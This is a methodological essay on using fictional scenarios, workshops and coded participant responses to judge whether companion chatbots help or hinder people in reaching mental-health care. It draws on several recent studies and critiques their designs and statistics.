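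Writers can easily settle the chatbot's role by accident when they describe the situation. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) gave young adults four situations as starting points for designing responsible AI. One concerns people who are thinking about professional support, or who already have it and struggle between appointments. They turn to a chatbot for help to "find, prepare for, and stay engaged with human care". That description suits a design exercise, but a team using it in an evaluation would be assuming that the chatbot helps people find care and stay with it, which is what the team wants to test.

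At least one scenario should be about someone for whom care is scarce. *Situated* describes a set of design fictions about mobility, one of which follows a family in an informal settlement that is short of resources. The story includes the invented products but centres on the family. A story about a companion chatbot could centre in the same way on Teresa, who cleans offices at night in a county with no psychiatrist. The advice to "speak to a professional" might get a student with a free counselling service to book an appointment, but it gives Teresa nothing to do next. The chatbot can hardly displace care she couldn't reach, but it could fail to mention a telephone clinic that would have taken her. The team would miss this failure if all its characters were students.

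### Mark the turns and write three versions

A turn is a point in the story where someone or something could plausibly act differently and so change the character's path to care. The writer drafts the story, then goes back and marks the turns. In the story of Colin, the bus driver who cancels his counselling appointment, one turn comes when the chatbot replies, another when he sees the cancellation link, and perhaps a third on Friday morning if he sleeps badly again.

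Some turns in a scenario are outside the control of the user and the chatbot. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) includes "product sunsetting", in which a company shuts a product down, among the risks that need detailed study. Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the possibility of a sale. Brinsa reports an opening bid of $10 million for a package that includes the app and its users' chats, on condition that a court allows the chats to be transferred without asking the users again. A user who reads about this might stop confiding in the app. The user's next action is another turn, and it could be confiding in a person for the first time.

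The writer chooses one turn in the conversation and writes a helpful, a harmful and an uneventful version of what follows. The character, the service and everything before that turn stay the same. If the character has a kind mother and a free clinic in the helpful version but neither in the harmful one, readers can't tell what the chatbot contributed.

Writers often put the least work into the scenario in which the chatbot helps. *Experiencing Utopia. A Positive Approach to Design Fiction* (2021) notes that only a few approaches to design fiction explicitly reject irony as destructive. A scenario in which the chatbot helps needs as many believable steps as one in which it does harm, or it will read like an advertisement.

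For the harmful version, the writer can use the definition from Knox and colleagues, who count someone as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. The writer should say which comparison the story depends on. A chatbot may leave a lonely man no worse off than he was before, but worse off than he would have been if it had a better crisis message.

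The uneventful version describes a night when the chatbot is present and nothing notable happens. Designers of fictional products often try to make them seem this ordinary. *Experiencing the Future Mundane* (2024) describes putting an invented thing in the background of a scene, as if it were ordinary, so that people can imagine living with it. A companion chatbot is already ordinary to its users, and presumably many evenings with it lead to nothing. Writing about one of those evenings reminds the team that a chat does not necessarily cause what happens after it.

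Each version then has to continue until the character either stays with the help, the last step of access to care, or clearly gives up. The difficult part may only start with the referral, which is a tempting place to end because it feels like a rescue.

Finally, the writer marks every statement in the text as documented, assumed or invented, and adds a source and a date to the documented ones. These notes are best kept in a separate table, since a story full of references is hard to read. When the company changes its age rules, the team can look up which scenarios to rewrite.

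### Three stories about one proposed system

*Adaptive LLM Agents*, a November 2025 paper by Priyanka Singh and Sebastian von Mammen of the University of Würzburg, contains three stories about a mental-health companion. The system exists only as a proposal. It would first measure how far a user accepts being ill, then choose one of three agents, each with its own manner, to talk to them.

The measure is the Acceptance of Illness Scale (AIS), which has eight statements. The version that *Mediating role of disease acceptance* describes includes "I have difficulty adjusting to the limitations imposed by my illness". Patients rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Totals run from 8 to 40, and a higher total means greater acceptance. Singh and von Mammen divide the totals into three bands.

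| AIS score | Acceptance | Agent | What the agent does | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–18 | Low | L | Builds trust, treats mixed feelings as normal and explains depression gently before suggesting any tasks | Riya, 17, at home |
| 19–29 | Moderate | M | Helps the user question unhelpful thoughts and plan activities | Jonas, 42, in a workplace programme |
| 30–40 | High | H | Works on preventing relapse and nudges the user towards professional care when warning signs build up | Sara, 35, in daily life |

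The first score only sets the starting point. The system then tracks the user's language, mood, feedback and success with tasks. It blends in the next agent gradually and returns to the last confirmed style when its confidence is low. Certain signs trigger a human review or a crisis procedure.

Riya has withdrawn from school and friends, and her parents encourage her to install the companion. She reluctantly fills in the questionnaire and gets the L-agent. For several weeks it reflects her feelings back to her and occasionally suggests a small experiment. After she mentions hopelessness several times, the system recommends human follow-up. The school counselling service then sees a profile marked high distress and low acceptance, with a request to consider contacting her.

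Jonas has a chronic mood disorder and uses the companion through his employer. The M-agent gives him exercises that fit into short breaks. Human resources and management see anonymous totals for acceptance scores and app use, and the company uses them to argue that its programme improves "resilience". Over time, employees come to feel they should use the app and show that they are coping.

Sara, a graphic designer with recurrent depression, keeps a relapse-prevention plan with the H-agent. When warning signs build up over several days, the agent becomes more insistent and reminds her that she can turn to trusted friends, peer support or professional help.

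Jonas's story is the best of the three. Nobody in it breaks a rule or reads his messages, and the data are anonymous, yet the staff still come under pressure. A privacy review could easily miss this because the pressure affects the whole workforce rather than one employee whose private information was exposed. The story could also have addressed access to care, since an employee who has to look resilient may be reluctant to ask for a morning off to see a doctor.

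Comparing the stories also shows that only the H-agent, not the L-agent or M-agent, is designed to nudge users towards professional care, which is easy to miss in a diagram. Outside the crisis procedures, the users who most accept that they are ill therefore get the clearest push towards treatment. There may be good clinical reasons to go slowly with someone like Riya, but the trade-off deserves its own scenario.

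The AIS would make another good plot turn. Its items refer to "my illness", but Singh and von Mammen want to write about people with symptoms and no diagnosis. They associate low scores with denial, yet a user who denies being ill might disagree that an illness limits her, score near the top and start with the H-agent. Riya's age is also a problem, since *The Influence of Antiarrhythmic Device Intervention on Biopsychosocial Functioning and Anxiety* describes the scale as a tool for adults. Researchers also disagree on the score bands. A score of 33 counts as high for Singh and von Mammen and in *Illness Acceptance Among Adults with Melanoma*, but as moderate in *Selected Demographic and Temperamental Characteristics of Patients with Lung Cancer*, where high acceptance starts at 37.

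The larger limits are on what conclusions the stories can support. Singh and von Mammen head them "Hypothesis 1", "Hypothesis 2" and "Hypothesis 3", but they had no participants, comparator or outcome data, and none of the headings states a prediction that could turn out false. For example, "Low acceptance at home" describes a setting, whereas a hypothesis would be that users who start with the agent matching their score are less likely to drop out than users who all start with the same one. They do call the scenarios fictional and write that empirical work remains essential, so a careful reader will not be misled, though someone who only skims the headings might be.

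The scenarios are also meant to explore how such agents might influence access to care, but all three end before anyone receives care. Riya's ends when the school service sees the request to consider outreach, before anyone there contacts her. Jonas's ends with an expectation at work, and Sara's with a reminder. None is about someone who has nowhere to get help, although the paper's stated concern is people who often have no access to professional care.

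### Riya with an ordinary companion app

Riya's story depends heavily on the link between the companion and her school. An ordinary companion app has no such link, so here is her story without it.

Riya is 17 and lives in California. Since January she has skipped swimming practice and eaten lunch alone. Her parents know she talks to a companion app at night, and they think it is better for her than scrolling. The app restricts chat for users under 18, so she has entered a birth date that makes her 19. One night in March she writes that she can't see the point of anything and that nobody would notice if she weren't there. A card with a crisis number covers the chat. She can tap the number or close the card. Her parents get no message, and the school does not know she has the app.

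| Detail | Status | Basis, or what to check |
|---|---|---|
| A false birth date gets Riya in | Documented elsewhere | Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, on Character.AI |
| A crisis card appears | Partly documented | Tobey and colleagues on the duty to refer; the card's design is invented |
| The app recognises Riya's words as a risk | Assumed | Type in her sentence, in several wordings |
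| Her parents get no message | Assumed | Check what parents can see when the app takes the user for an adult |
| Her parents approve of the app | Invented | Ask parents |

The entry about the birth date shows why the details matter, because Riya's story could change with the app even before she types anything about how she feels. Hwb notes that Character.AI's users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it, although Fortune reported that the company was introducing new age checks. Riya's lie might fail on ChatGPT. *mandate age checks on ai chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026 and that its system moves registered users it detects as under 18 to teen accounts.

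When the card appears, the story can go several ways. Each depends on an assumption that the team should write down.

Riya may contact a counsellor. She closes the card, but on the bus the next morning she rereads what she wrote to the chatbot. At lunch she goes to the school counsellor and holds out her phone because she can't say it aloud. They meet every week until June, when the school closes for the summer and nobody has arranged anything to replace the sessions. The assumption is that writing the sentence to a chatbot makes it easier to show it to a person. If writing it down was all Riya needed, she doesn't go to the counsellor. Following the scenario through to June also reveals the lack of summer support, which has nothing to do with the app.

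Riya may instead hide her distress. She takes the card to mean she has said something wrong. The next night she writes only that she is tired, and no card appears. By April she and the chatbot talk mostly about a television series, and anyone who read the chats would think she was better. This story assumes that Riya can tell which words set off the card and would rather keep the conversation going than risk someone stepping in.

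Survey evidence makes Riya's secrecy believable. About 19% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice by late 2025, and 63.3% of those told no one, according to a survey in *JAMA Pediatrics* cited in *ai chatbots and teens' mental health* (Moen, 2026). However, the survey does not show that a warning makes anyone more secretive. The two comparisons that Knox and colleagues use lead to different conclusions about whether the app harmed Riya. It may have done no harm compared with having no app, because she might have told nobody anyway, but it may have harmed her compared with an app whose card explained who can and cannot see her messages.

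In another version, Riya's parents assume the app is enough. Her mother has been meaning to ring the family doctor, but Riya seems calmer in the evenings and says the app helps, so her mother puts off the call and by summer has stopped thinking about it. The app displaced the call only if her mother would otherwise have made it. A parent may have little other evidence of how a child is doing, since, as Brinsa puts it, a quiet afternoon and a dangerous one can look the same from the kitchen. Alerts might not solve this, because a mother who had linked her account to Riya's could take the lack of a warning as good news when the system may have missed something.

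Another scenario could assume that the service has a waiting list. Riya rings the county's youth mental-health service, and a receptionist offers her an appointment in eleven weeks. That figure is an invented assumption about the service's capacity, and the team can replace it with the real one by asking. Riya talks to the app every night while she waits. She may arrive at the appointment with a clear account of what is wrong, or cancel in week nine because she feels well enough. In either case, the team could easily credit or blame the chatbot for something that the wait made possible.

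In the uneventful version, Riya closes the card, asks the chatbot about the television series and goes to sleep. In June she is swimming again and can't say why. The assumption here is that she would have recovered at about the same speed without the app.

The rewritten story shows how much the original depended on its link to the school. In Singh and von Mammen's version, the system prompts an adult to look for Riya. With an ordinary app, Riya or her parents have to seek help themselves, however kind the chatbot's replies are.

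### One message, two replies

A team that wants to examine a single turn may not need a whole story. In *Who Cares?*, a 2026 workshop paper, Branch and Covaci use three short vignettes, each with one user message and two replies. They set up two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, told one to be warm and acknowledge feelings and the other to be neutral and stick to the task, and then gave both the same message.

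In one vignette, the user has not slept for days and thinks that everyone would be better off without them. They do not want to call anyone, and they ask the chatbot to stay with them. Both replies urge the user to contact emergency services or a crisis line, and both offer to help write a message to someone they trust. But the warm reply also includes the words "I can stay with you in this conversation". Branch and Covaci argue that this implies a promise of company that the system cannot keep once the session ends. They accept that the neutral reply may feel dismissive to someone who has asked for company, and suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by clear steps towards human help.

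Another user says the chatbot sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. Branch and Covaci worry that a person with dementia might take in the chatbot's warmth but miss its correction. In the remaining vignette, someone wants to know why their application was rejected. Branch and Covaci point out that a public-service chatbot that says it is sorry seems to take the applicant's side, although it speaks for the institution that rejected the application.

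Vignettes have an advantage over Riya's story because the situation stays the same and both replies are on one page, so readers can point to the sentence that makes the difference. It is still hard to change only the tone. In the crisis vignette, the neutral reply offers to find the right crisis contact for the user's location and the warm one doesn't. For access to care, that difference in practical help may matter more than the tone. A team that copies this method should check that both replies offer the same services, or vary the service instead of the tone.

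A vignette also ends as soon as the chatbot has replied, so it can raise the question of whether a warm reply keeps someone talking, but it can't show whether that person then goes to a clinic. Branch and Covaci acknowledge that they wrote the vignettes to bring out tensions in design, used one family of models, lightly edited the replies and did not test how users respond. The writer could usefully combine the two forms by putting a pair of replies at the point where Riya sees the card, then continuing the story from each.

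### Signs of a poor scenario

The easiest fault to spot is a service that always answers. The character rings, a kind person picks up, and there is a free appointment on Thursday. Stories like this make every referral look like a success. The team should give the service its real opening hours, fees and waiting time, even if this makes the story end badly.

Blaming a single villain also makes a scenario too simple. If a greedy company's chatbot begs the user not to see a therapist, readers will agree that this is bad but learn little about milder cases. They will also conclude that removing the villain solves the problem. In Jonas's workplace and Riya's family, most people mean well, and it is still hard to say who should have acted.

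Writers often leave out the other places a user could turn for help, such as a sister, teacher, search engine or another app, so whatever the chatbot does becomes decisive. Some people are that isolated, but the writer should choose this deliberately and mark it as an assumption. The chatbot can also be unrealistic, with perfect sympathy in one version and stupid replies in the other. Replies collected from the real product during the walkthrough are usually more awkward and more believable than invented ones.

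For *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond* (2022), five trained raters judged design fictions on five criteria, including plausibility, which meant consistency with the story's own fictional setting. That standard is reasonable for an invented product, since there is nothing outside the story to check it against. However, a scenario about a chatbot already in use can meet it and still get facts about the chatbot wrong, such as its age limit.

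Another useful test is to replace the chatbot with a diary and reread the story. If nothing changes, the story is not really about the chatbot. The version in which Riya hides her distress passes, because a diary never shows a warning. The waiting-list version nearly fails, since she could have written in a notebook for eleven weeks and cancelled in the ninth. That version may still be worth showing to the people who run the service.

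## Having users, clinicians and designers respond to the scenarios

A scenario contains only what its writer knew or guessed. In one version of 17-year-old Riya's story, she thinks the crisis card in her companion app means she has said something wrong. A teenager can tell the team whether that reaction is realistic. A school counsellor knows what happens after a pupil shows them her phone, and a designer knows how hard the card would be to change.

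The answers from users, clinicians and designers are evidence about the scenario and about what these people know and want, but they don't show how many girls react to the card as Riya does.

### Whom to invite

Users can describe the details that determine whether someone taps the number or closes the card, such as who is asleep in the next room. But they can't be sure what they would have done without the chatbot, and a team that recruits through the app meets only people who still have it. Clinicians know how long the waiting list is and what the patients who reach them say about their chatbots. Designers know what the app could do instead, though those who work for the company may be slow to see harm in it. A receptionist may be more useful than any of these groups for the story of Colin, who cancels his counselling appointment from a text message.

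In *Where is Vincent?*, Lee, Frank and colleagues (2022) gave the same story to four philosophers, five engineers and seven designers, in separate groups. In the story, a woman called Jen has several efficient bots that shop, schedule and pay bills for her, and one inefficient bot called Vincent. His makers sold him as a "self-care" bot, but Jen comforts him every night. Vincent has now been silent for three days. Jen wonders whether he needs help, then decides she might wait one more day, since he is only a chatbot. Each group discussed the story for just under an hour. A facilitator had opening questions ready, such as what Jen believes about Vincent, and encouraged quieter members to speak.

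The philosophers, designers and engineers had much the same hopes and worries. They thought that caring for a bot could teach people to care for themselves and others, that people may read their own feelings into a machine, and that they may come to define themselves partly through their bots. Philosophers talked about intrinsic value and engineers about feasibility, but Minha Lee and colleagues concluded that profession mattered far less than they had expected. One reason may be that the philosophers and designers worked at a technical university or a large technology company, and the engineers enjoyed philosophy. A team that invites a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a nurse from the same clinic could likewise hear much the same view from all three, expressed in different terms.

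The participants came close to the subject of care several times. A designer suggested that Vincent might detect hidden depression, an engineer compared Vincent's job to a therapist's, and a philosopher worried that Jen was giving a bot care that a friend could have used. But the facilitator did not ask about seeking care, so the study has no findings on whether Jen would look for help herself. The story suits that question because Jen also has a human doctor, whose sensible advice about her supplements made her wince. A team studying access could use the same story and ask whom Jen talks to on the fourth day. Real users have faced that question when companies withdrew their companion chatbots.

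### Reading, changing or writing a story

Reading a scenario is the quickest way to take part, and everyone responds to the same one, so the team can compare reactions. The drawback is that the writer has already decided what matters.

A team can loosen this a little by revealing the technology in stages. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, interviewed 16 people aged 13 to 17 about four fictional tools: a scribe that summarises medical appointments, a calculator of health risks, a health tracker and a chatbot called MedHealthGPT. They developed the scenarios with two doctors and presented each as a picture with a few sentences. The interviewer first discussed a version close to what exists today, then added more advanced features. The chatbot that suggested causes for symptoms became a therapist that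 could diagnose mental illness, and the scribe gained a camera. Most participants had liked the scribe when it only listened, but they objected to being filmed. Participants could discuss Riya's story in the same way, starting with the card as it is and then considering one that also alerts her mother.

Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to addressing access to care. Participants would ask the chatbot about a headache or another minor problem, but several said they would go to a doctor with anything serious, or would trust only a doctor's diagnosis. One thought it could help teenagers with an addiction who can't face telling a parent or counsellor, because they could have therapy without anyone finding out. That would count as displaced care-seeking only if those teenagers would otherwise have told someone. Participants' concerns about the scribe applied to a later step,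 when the patient is already in the room with the doctor. One feared that the doctor would pass its notes on mental health to a parent, and another thought that teenagers who take drugs would find it even harder to talk with an AI listening. Most liked the idea of a tracker that could alert their doctor.

These are stated intentions, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. Jamie Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from two summer programmes about careers in healthcare, and 14 of the 16 participants were female. Teenagers who spend part of the summer learning about medicine may well be more willing than most to go to a hospital. MedHealthGPT is a medical adviser that offers emotional support, so the answers might have differed for a chatbot that a teenager thinks of as a friend.

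The team can also let participants change the story. It can stop at a turn, such as the moment when Colin sees the cancellation link, and ask what would have to be different for him to keep his appointment. One person might remove the link, and another might give him a sister who asks how the counselling is going. Each change shows what that person believes decides the outcome, which may be something the writer never considered. The responses become hard to compare, though, because after a few changes each participant has a different version of the story. The team can limit this problem by recording first reactions to the original and allowing changes only after the turn.

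Participants have the most freedom when they write a story from scratch, and they can reveal things they would not say in an interview. Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier project in which researchers asked children to answer questions from Martians about a school day on Earth. The children wrote about everyday habits that the researchers had failed to learn about in direct interviews. Similarly, someone who would never say "I cancelled because I was ashamed" might be willing to write that the character Colin cancelled for that reason.

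Writing also favours people who are comfortable doing it, and participants bring plots from elsewhere. *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019) discusses how science fiction influences the way people think about AI. Some scholars worry that this influence makes AI harder to design well, but the paper treats familiar fictional worlds as a useful place to explore values. For questions about access, the worry is justified. A story in which the chatbot plots to isolate its user from all human contact may draw mostly on films and tell the team little about clinics. Asking participants why they chose an event can help, since two people might both write that Colin cancels, one to defend his independence and the other to warn against cancelling. Kieslich and colleagues linked the impacts in their participants' stories to the writers' values to explain why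 those impacts mattered to them.

### Alone or together

Jamie Lee and colleagues interviewed each teenager separately for an hour over Zoom. Separate interviews suit private subjects, because it is easier for teenagers to admit hiding things from their parents when nobody from school is listening. But they are slow, and participants don't hear each other's ideas, which might change their minds.

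The engineers' discussion of Vincent produced a rule that an interview with any one of them might not have. One said that nobody would want their therapist to talk to their grocery supplier. Another replied that a therapist who knew what you ate might give better advice, and a third pointed out that the grocer might then learn about your psychological problems. After a few more exchanges, they arrived at a rule that none of them had started with: a mental-health app could receive information about the user's life but should not pass any on. That rule is worth debating for a companion chatbot that could send summaries to a clinic.

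The team should record the disagreements that led to the rule as well as the rule itself, noting who objected, to what, and whether they changed their mind or just stopped talking. Cheon and colleagues observe that researchers who run design fiction workshops often focus on the outcome, such as a finished story or prototype. When values conflict, the disagreement that preceded the outcome is usually more informative.

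In a mixed group, a patient may not want to contradict a psychiatrist, especially one who works at the clinic where the patient is on the waiting list. The team can have patients and clinicians respond separately, then show each group the other's comments without names.

A longer workshop gives people time to make something. *Future Wellbeing* (Hashmati, Skoog and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-day workshop on virtual companions and mental health, planned for a conference in Yokohama. Participants would hear a half-hour briefing on mental health and the intended user, discuss story outlines in small groups, and choose an aspect of virtual companions and a format (a short story, manga, poster or prototype). They would then have two hours to make it and another hour to present and discuss the results. Hashmati and colleagues wanted to explore what companions for people with anxiety or depression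 could look like, and their possible advantages and disadvantages. They also hoped to teach researchers the method and collect the stories in a book.

The published paper is a plan and contains no findings. It is a sensible plan for producing stories, but the invited participants are researchers and students who work on virtual companions, mental health or computers that respond to emotion. People with anxiety or depression appear mainly as the subject of the briefing, though some of the researchers presumably have one of these conditions. For a study of access, someone who has spent months trying to get an appointment should give that briefing and take part in the rest of the day.

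### Protecting people who have been in distress

Some of the people who could best correct Riya's story have been in her situation. The team should invite them, but reading about her could remind them of a very bad night of their own.

Talking about a fictional character such as Riya gives participants some privacy, but it can also lead them to reveal more than they intended. A man explaining why Colin would cancel may realize as he speaks that he is describing his own divorce to six strangers. The facilitator should therefore tell everyone at the start that they are free to keep to the character, skip a question or leave, and that they will be paid whatever they choose.

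Minha Lee and colleagues had participants sign consent forms before showing them the story of Vincent. This keeps first reactions fresh and does little harm when the subject is a missing chatbot. But when a story mentions suicide, people need to know before they agree to take part. A short description of the subject is enough and doesn't have to give away the ending. The story never needs to describe a method of suicide.

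Before the first session, the team should decide what it will do if someone says they are in danger now. A clinician who is not running the session should be available to talk to that person privately. The consent form should explain what the team would have to pass on and to whom, because a teenager who learns this only after speaking has had much the same experience as Riya had with her card. It also makes sense not to end on the harmful version of a scenario, and to check on participants the next day if they have agreed to it.

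Requiring parental consent protects teenagers, but it also affects which teenagers take part. Jamie Lee and colleagues obtained signed forms from both parents and participants, which is normal practice for this age group. Riya, who uses the app with a false birth date and tells her parents little about how she feels, would have to ask her mother to sign a form about the app before she could join a study like this one. Teams should discuss this with their ethics board early, since some boards allow exceptions for older teenagers. If no exception is granted, they should report that the most secretive users are missing.

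### Sorting the responses

Researchers usually analyse responses by coding them, which means attaching a short label to each relevant remark. Both Lee studies built their labels from the transcripts, which lets researchers notice things they did not expect, such as teenagers worrying more about their parents than about hackers. Researchers can instead fix the list of labels in advance. This lets them compare groups or studies, but they tend to put remarks that do not fit the list under the nearest label, which hides what was different about them.

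For access to care, a fixed list of labels could start with the six steps from recognising a need to continuing treatment, and add whether the participant expects the chatbot to help, hinder or make no difference at each one. If a participant read Riya's story and said, "She'd close the card and feel silly for having thought of ringing anyone," the coder would label the step as deciding to seek help, the effect as hindering, and the reason as embarrassment. Remarks that fit no step should get their own label.

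It also helps to code whom each remark is about. "She would never ring" is a guess about a fictional person, and "I would never ring" is a prediction about the speaker. "My brother had that card and never rang" is a report of something that happened, which the team can follow up with the brother's permission. All three can sound equally confident in a transcript, and the difference is easy to lose if they share a label.

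Two people should code the same responses separately, so that the team can see how far the result depends on who did the coding. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 60% and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

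### An experiment with stories by language models

Writing good scenarios takes time, but a language model can produce hundreds in an afternoon. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates scenarios this way and a test of whether the stories changed what people wrote about harm.

They started with 38 ideas for health products and had GPT-4o turn each into ten situations, specifying the user, the person affected, the expected benefit, the possible harm and how things go wrong. A language model then acted out each situation turn by turn, including what the characters thought and how the equipment responded, and condensed the record into a story of about five sentences. In one story, a student called Jordan smiles through a video appointment while hiding suicidal thoughts. Software that reads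 her face gives a low risk score, so her therapist skips the questions about suicide and offers advice on managing her workload, and Jordan stops coming to appointments.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated the stories by comparing them with ones GPT-4o had written from a simple plot outline. Two graduate students preferred the new stories in 88% of comparisons when Llama had written them, and in 76% when Gemma had. The results were similar when GPT-4o was the judge, including on how likely the events were. The researchers did not ask therapists whether other therapists really skip those questions.

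The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to three groups of 15. Everyone first had a tutorial on model cards, which are short documents that describe an AI system's purpose and risks. They then filled in part of a model card for a health product, listing at least two good and two bad uses. One group did this without stories. Another first read a positive and a negative story about the same product. The third spent about 15 minutes discussing such stories with a simulated moderator and two simulated experts, such as a doctor and an engineer, all run by a language model.

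Two coders sorted the harms that participants described into 17 types. To measure how widely the answers were spread, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of answers that belong to type i. The result, in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the type of a randomly chosen answer. The entropy is 0 if every answer is about privacy, because no question is needed, and 1 bit if half are about privacy and half about cost, because one question is enough. The maximum for 17 types is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, when all of them are equally common. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to picture, the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

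| | No stories | Stories | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms coded | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types named, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.329 | 2.927 | 3.701 |
| Equivalent number of equally common types | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |
| Service or benefit loss | 15 (24.2%) | 14 (20.3%) | 10 (14.7%) |

The harms that participants described became much more varied, though not much more numerous. Cultural harms and economic loss, for example, appeared only in the group that had the discussion. The benefits followed the same pattern, with entropy across 18 types rising from 2.407 to 3.242 and 3.868 bits.

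The bottom row matters more for a study of access, because service or benefit loss is the type of harm closest to access to care. It was already the second most common answer without any stories, but its share fell as entropy rose. Some fall in share is expected when answers spread out, but the count also fell, from 15 to 10. A team that used entropy to choose its method would have picked the one that produced the fewest answers about service or benefit loss.

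According to the abstract, people who read no stories focused mainly on privacy and well-being, at 79.1% of answers. Those two types make up only about 55% of answers, and the 79.1% figure also includes service or benefit loss.

Even this type is only loosely related to care-seeking. Zhao and colleagues define it as a health tool that works less well for some groups, who then benefit less. Another type, opportunity loss, covers unequal access to AI tools and accounted for three or four answers in each group. None of the 17 types describes a person who feels better after a chat and cancels an appointment. If a participant had written Colin's story, a coder would have had to file it under another type. Jordan's story ends with a patient leaving care, but the list has no type for that either. The experiment therefore can't show whether stories help people think about displaced care-seeking.

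A wider spread also doesn't mean greater accuracy. If all 15 people in a group had named the one harm that a product causes, their entropy would be 0, while a group that made wild, widely scattered guesses would score close to 4.09. Zhao and colleagues say that they measured breadth and did not assess whether the harms were correct, severe or possible to act on. They argue that breadth is what matters early in a design, which is reasonable for a product nobody has built but less so for a chatbot already in use.

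The coding adds further doubt, because agreement between coders was only moderate (kappa was 0.44 for harms and 0.40 for benefits) and entropy is sensitive to rare labels. In the discussion group, four types appeared once each and three appeared twice. If a different coder had labeled those ten answers as diminished well-being, the group's entropy would have been 2.99 bits, almost the same as for people who only read the stories but still well above the 2.33 bits of the group without stories. This test is deliberately harsh because it changes only the discussion group's labels. The coding problem therefore casts little doubt on the claim that stories with discussion broaden people's answers, but it weakens the claim that discussion adds much to reading.

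Zhao and colleagues report that all the differences were highly significant, with t-values between about 319 and 686. Comparing groups of 15 people would not plausibly give values that large. They probably come from bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws random samples from the same answers. If each sample counts as a new observation, drawing more samples can increase the t-value indefinitely without adding any participants.

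Besides the stories, both story groups also saw five extra slides about using stories to think through harms and benefits, and their sessions lasted longer. The discussion system offered optional hints, including "what if" questions about bias and misuse. A group with the same extra time and hints but no stories would have made a better comparison. It is hard to tell from the quotations whether the stories made the difference, because several that Zhao and colleagues attribute to story participants have participant numbers that their own list assigns to the group without stories.

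The participants all had coursework or an interest in model cards and AI ethics. Most came from computing or data analysis, and only three had a background in nursing or medicine. The group was well suited to discussing stereotyping in a face-reading algorithm, but there is no sign that any of them took part as a patient or knew how Jordan's university runs its counselling service.

A language model is most useful to a team evaluating a companion chatbot at the very beginning, when it can produce a long list of ways the chatbot might help or harm people. Someone who knows the service can then cross out the ones that could not happen there. The model should not do this itself, since it wrote the list.

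### Leading stories

When a story names a harm and participants then name it too, the team can't tell whether they recognised it or repeated it. Zhao and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write stories about unfair or stereotyped predictions, neglected cultural context, lost privacy and missing consent. Among people who read the stories, mentions of stereotyping rose from 3.2% to 10.1% of answers, and mentions of the erasure of social groups rose from none to 5.8%. The stories may have helped readers notice these harms, but they may also have supplied the answers.

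A second part of the same study makes the more sceptical explanation more plausible. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 participants simulated by a language model and again found that entropy rose with stories and discussion, which they treat as supporting evidence. But the simulated participants in the discussion condition had read a debate about risks such as privacy violations and cultural bias, and the share of cultural harms in their answers rose from zero to 17.6%. Privacy, which was also in the debate, became less common. The simulated participants had no experience of cultural harm to draw on, so the increase must have come from the text and the model, and the simulation mainly shows how easily a text can shape the answers people give after reading it.

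The simplest precaution is to list the harms and benefits that each story contains and count only the new ones that participants raise. Participants should also see the helpful, harmful and uneventful versions in varying order, or different participants should see different versions. If people who read only the version in which Riya talks to a counsellor still worry that the card might silence her, they didn't get that worry from the story. Questions can also lead participants. "How does the chatbot put Riya off getting help?" assumes that it does, while "What does Riya do next, and why?" lets them answer that she rings someone.

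### Agreement that proves little

All three groups who read about Vincent found his malfunction suspicious and thought he might be more sophisticated than he seemed. Their responses aren't independent findings, because they all read the same story. Minha Lee and colleagues deliberately wrote it to allow several interpretations, and a bot that disappears without explanation invites people to look for a hidden purpose. We can learn a good deal about the story from the groups' agreement, but not whether real chatbots pretend to be broken.

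The same thing can happen with more practical questions. Suppose eight counsellors read Colin's story and all agree that clients cancel appointments after a comforting chat. If one has seen it happen twice and the other seven find it plausible, the team has two second-hand cases and seven opinions. Group discussion can hide this, because participants soon treat a vivid anecdote from the first speaker as common knowledge.

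The facilitator can ask everyone to write down an answer before anyone speaks, then ask who has seen such a case and how they know that the chat was the reason. The report should say how many people gave each answer and how many had seen a case. It should also include dissenting views, even if only one counsellor disagrees, because that counsellor may work at the only clinic that phones people after they cancel and so may know more about why they did.

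### People who are missing

Sessions about companion chatbots attract people who are interested in them. People who gave one up or never wanted one have less reason to come, but they would also lose the Thursday walk-in if the counselling service closed it.

Kollig and Fiesler (2026) asked non-users of companion chatbots to write stories about someone who uses one. The writers were uninterested in the chatbots, resistant to them or disenchanted with them, but most of their stories ended well or neutrally. They sympathised with the main character and took a practical interest in how the chatbot might meet that person's needs, though they doubted that it could be human enough for true companionship. Kollig and Fiesler argue that moderate views like these deserve more attention in debates about controversial technology.

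Their main findings concern companionship and the character's needs, so they don't show whether the writers would expect the character to see a doctor. The kindness of the stories could even make this harder to find out, because a writer who wishes a lonely character well may give her a pleasant evening with the chatbot and end the story without saying what happens to the lump she hasn't mentioned to anyone. A team using the method could ask participants to continue the story until the character has either received care or stopped looking for it.

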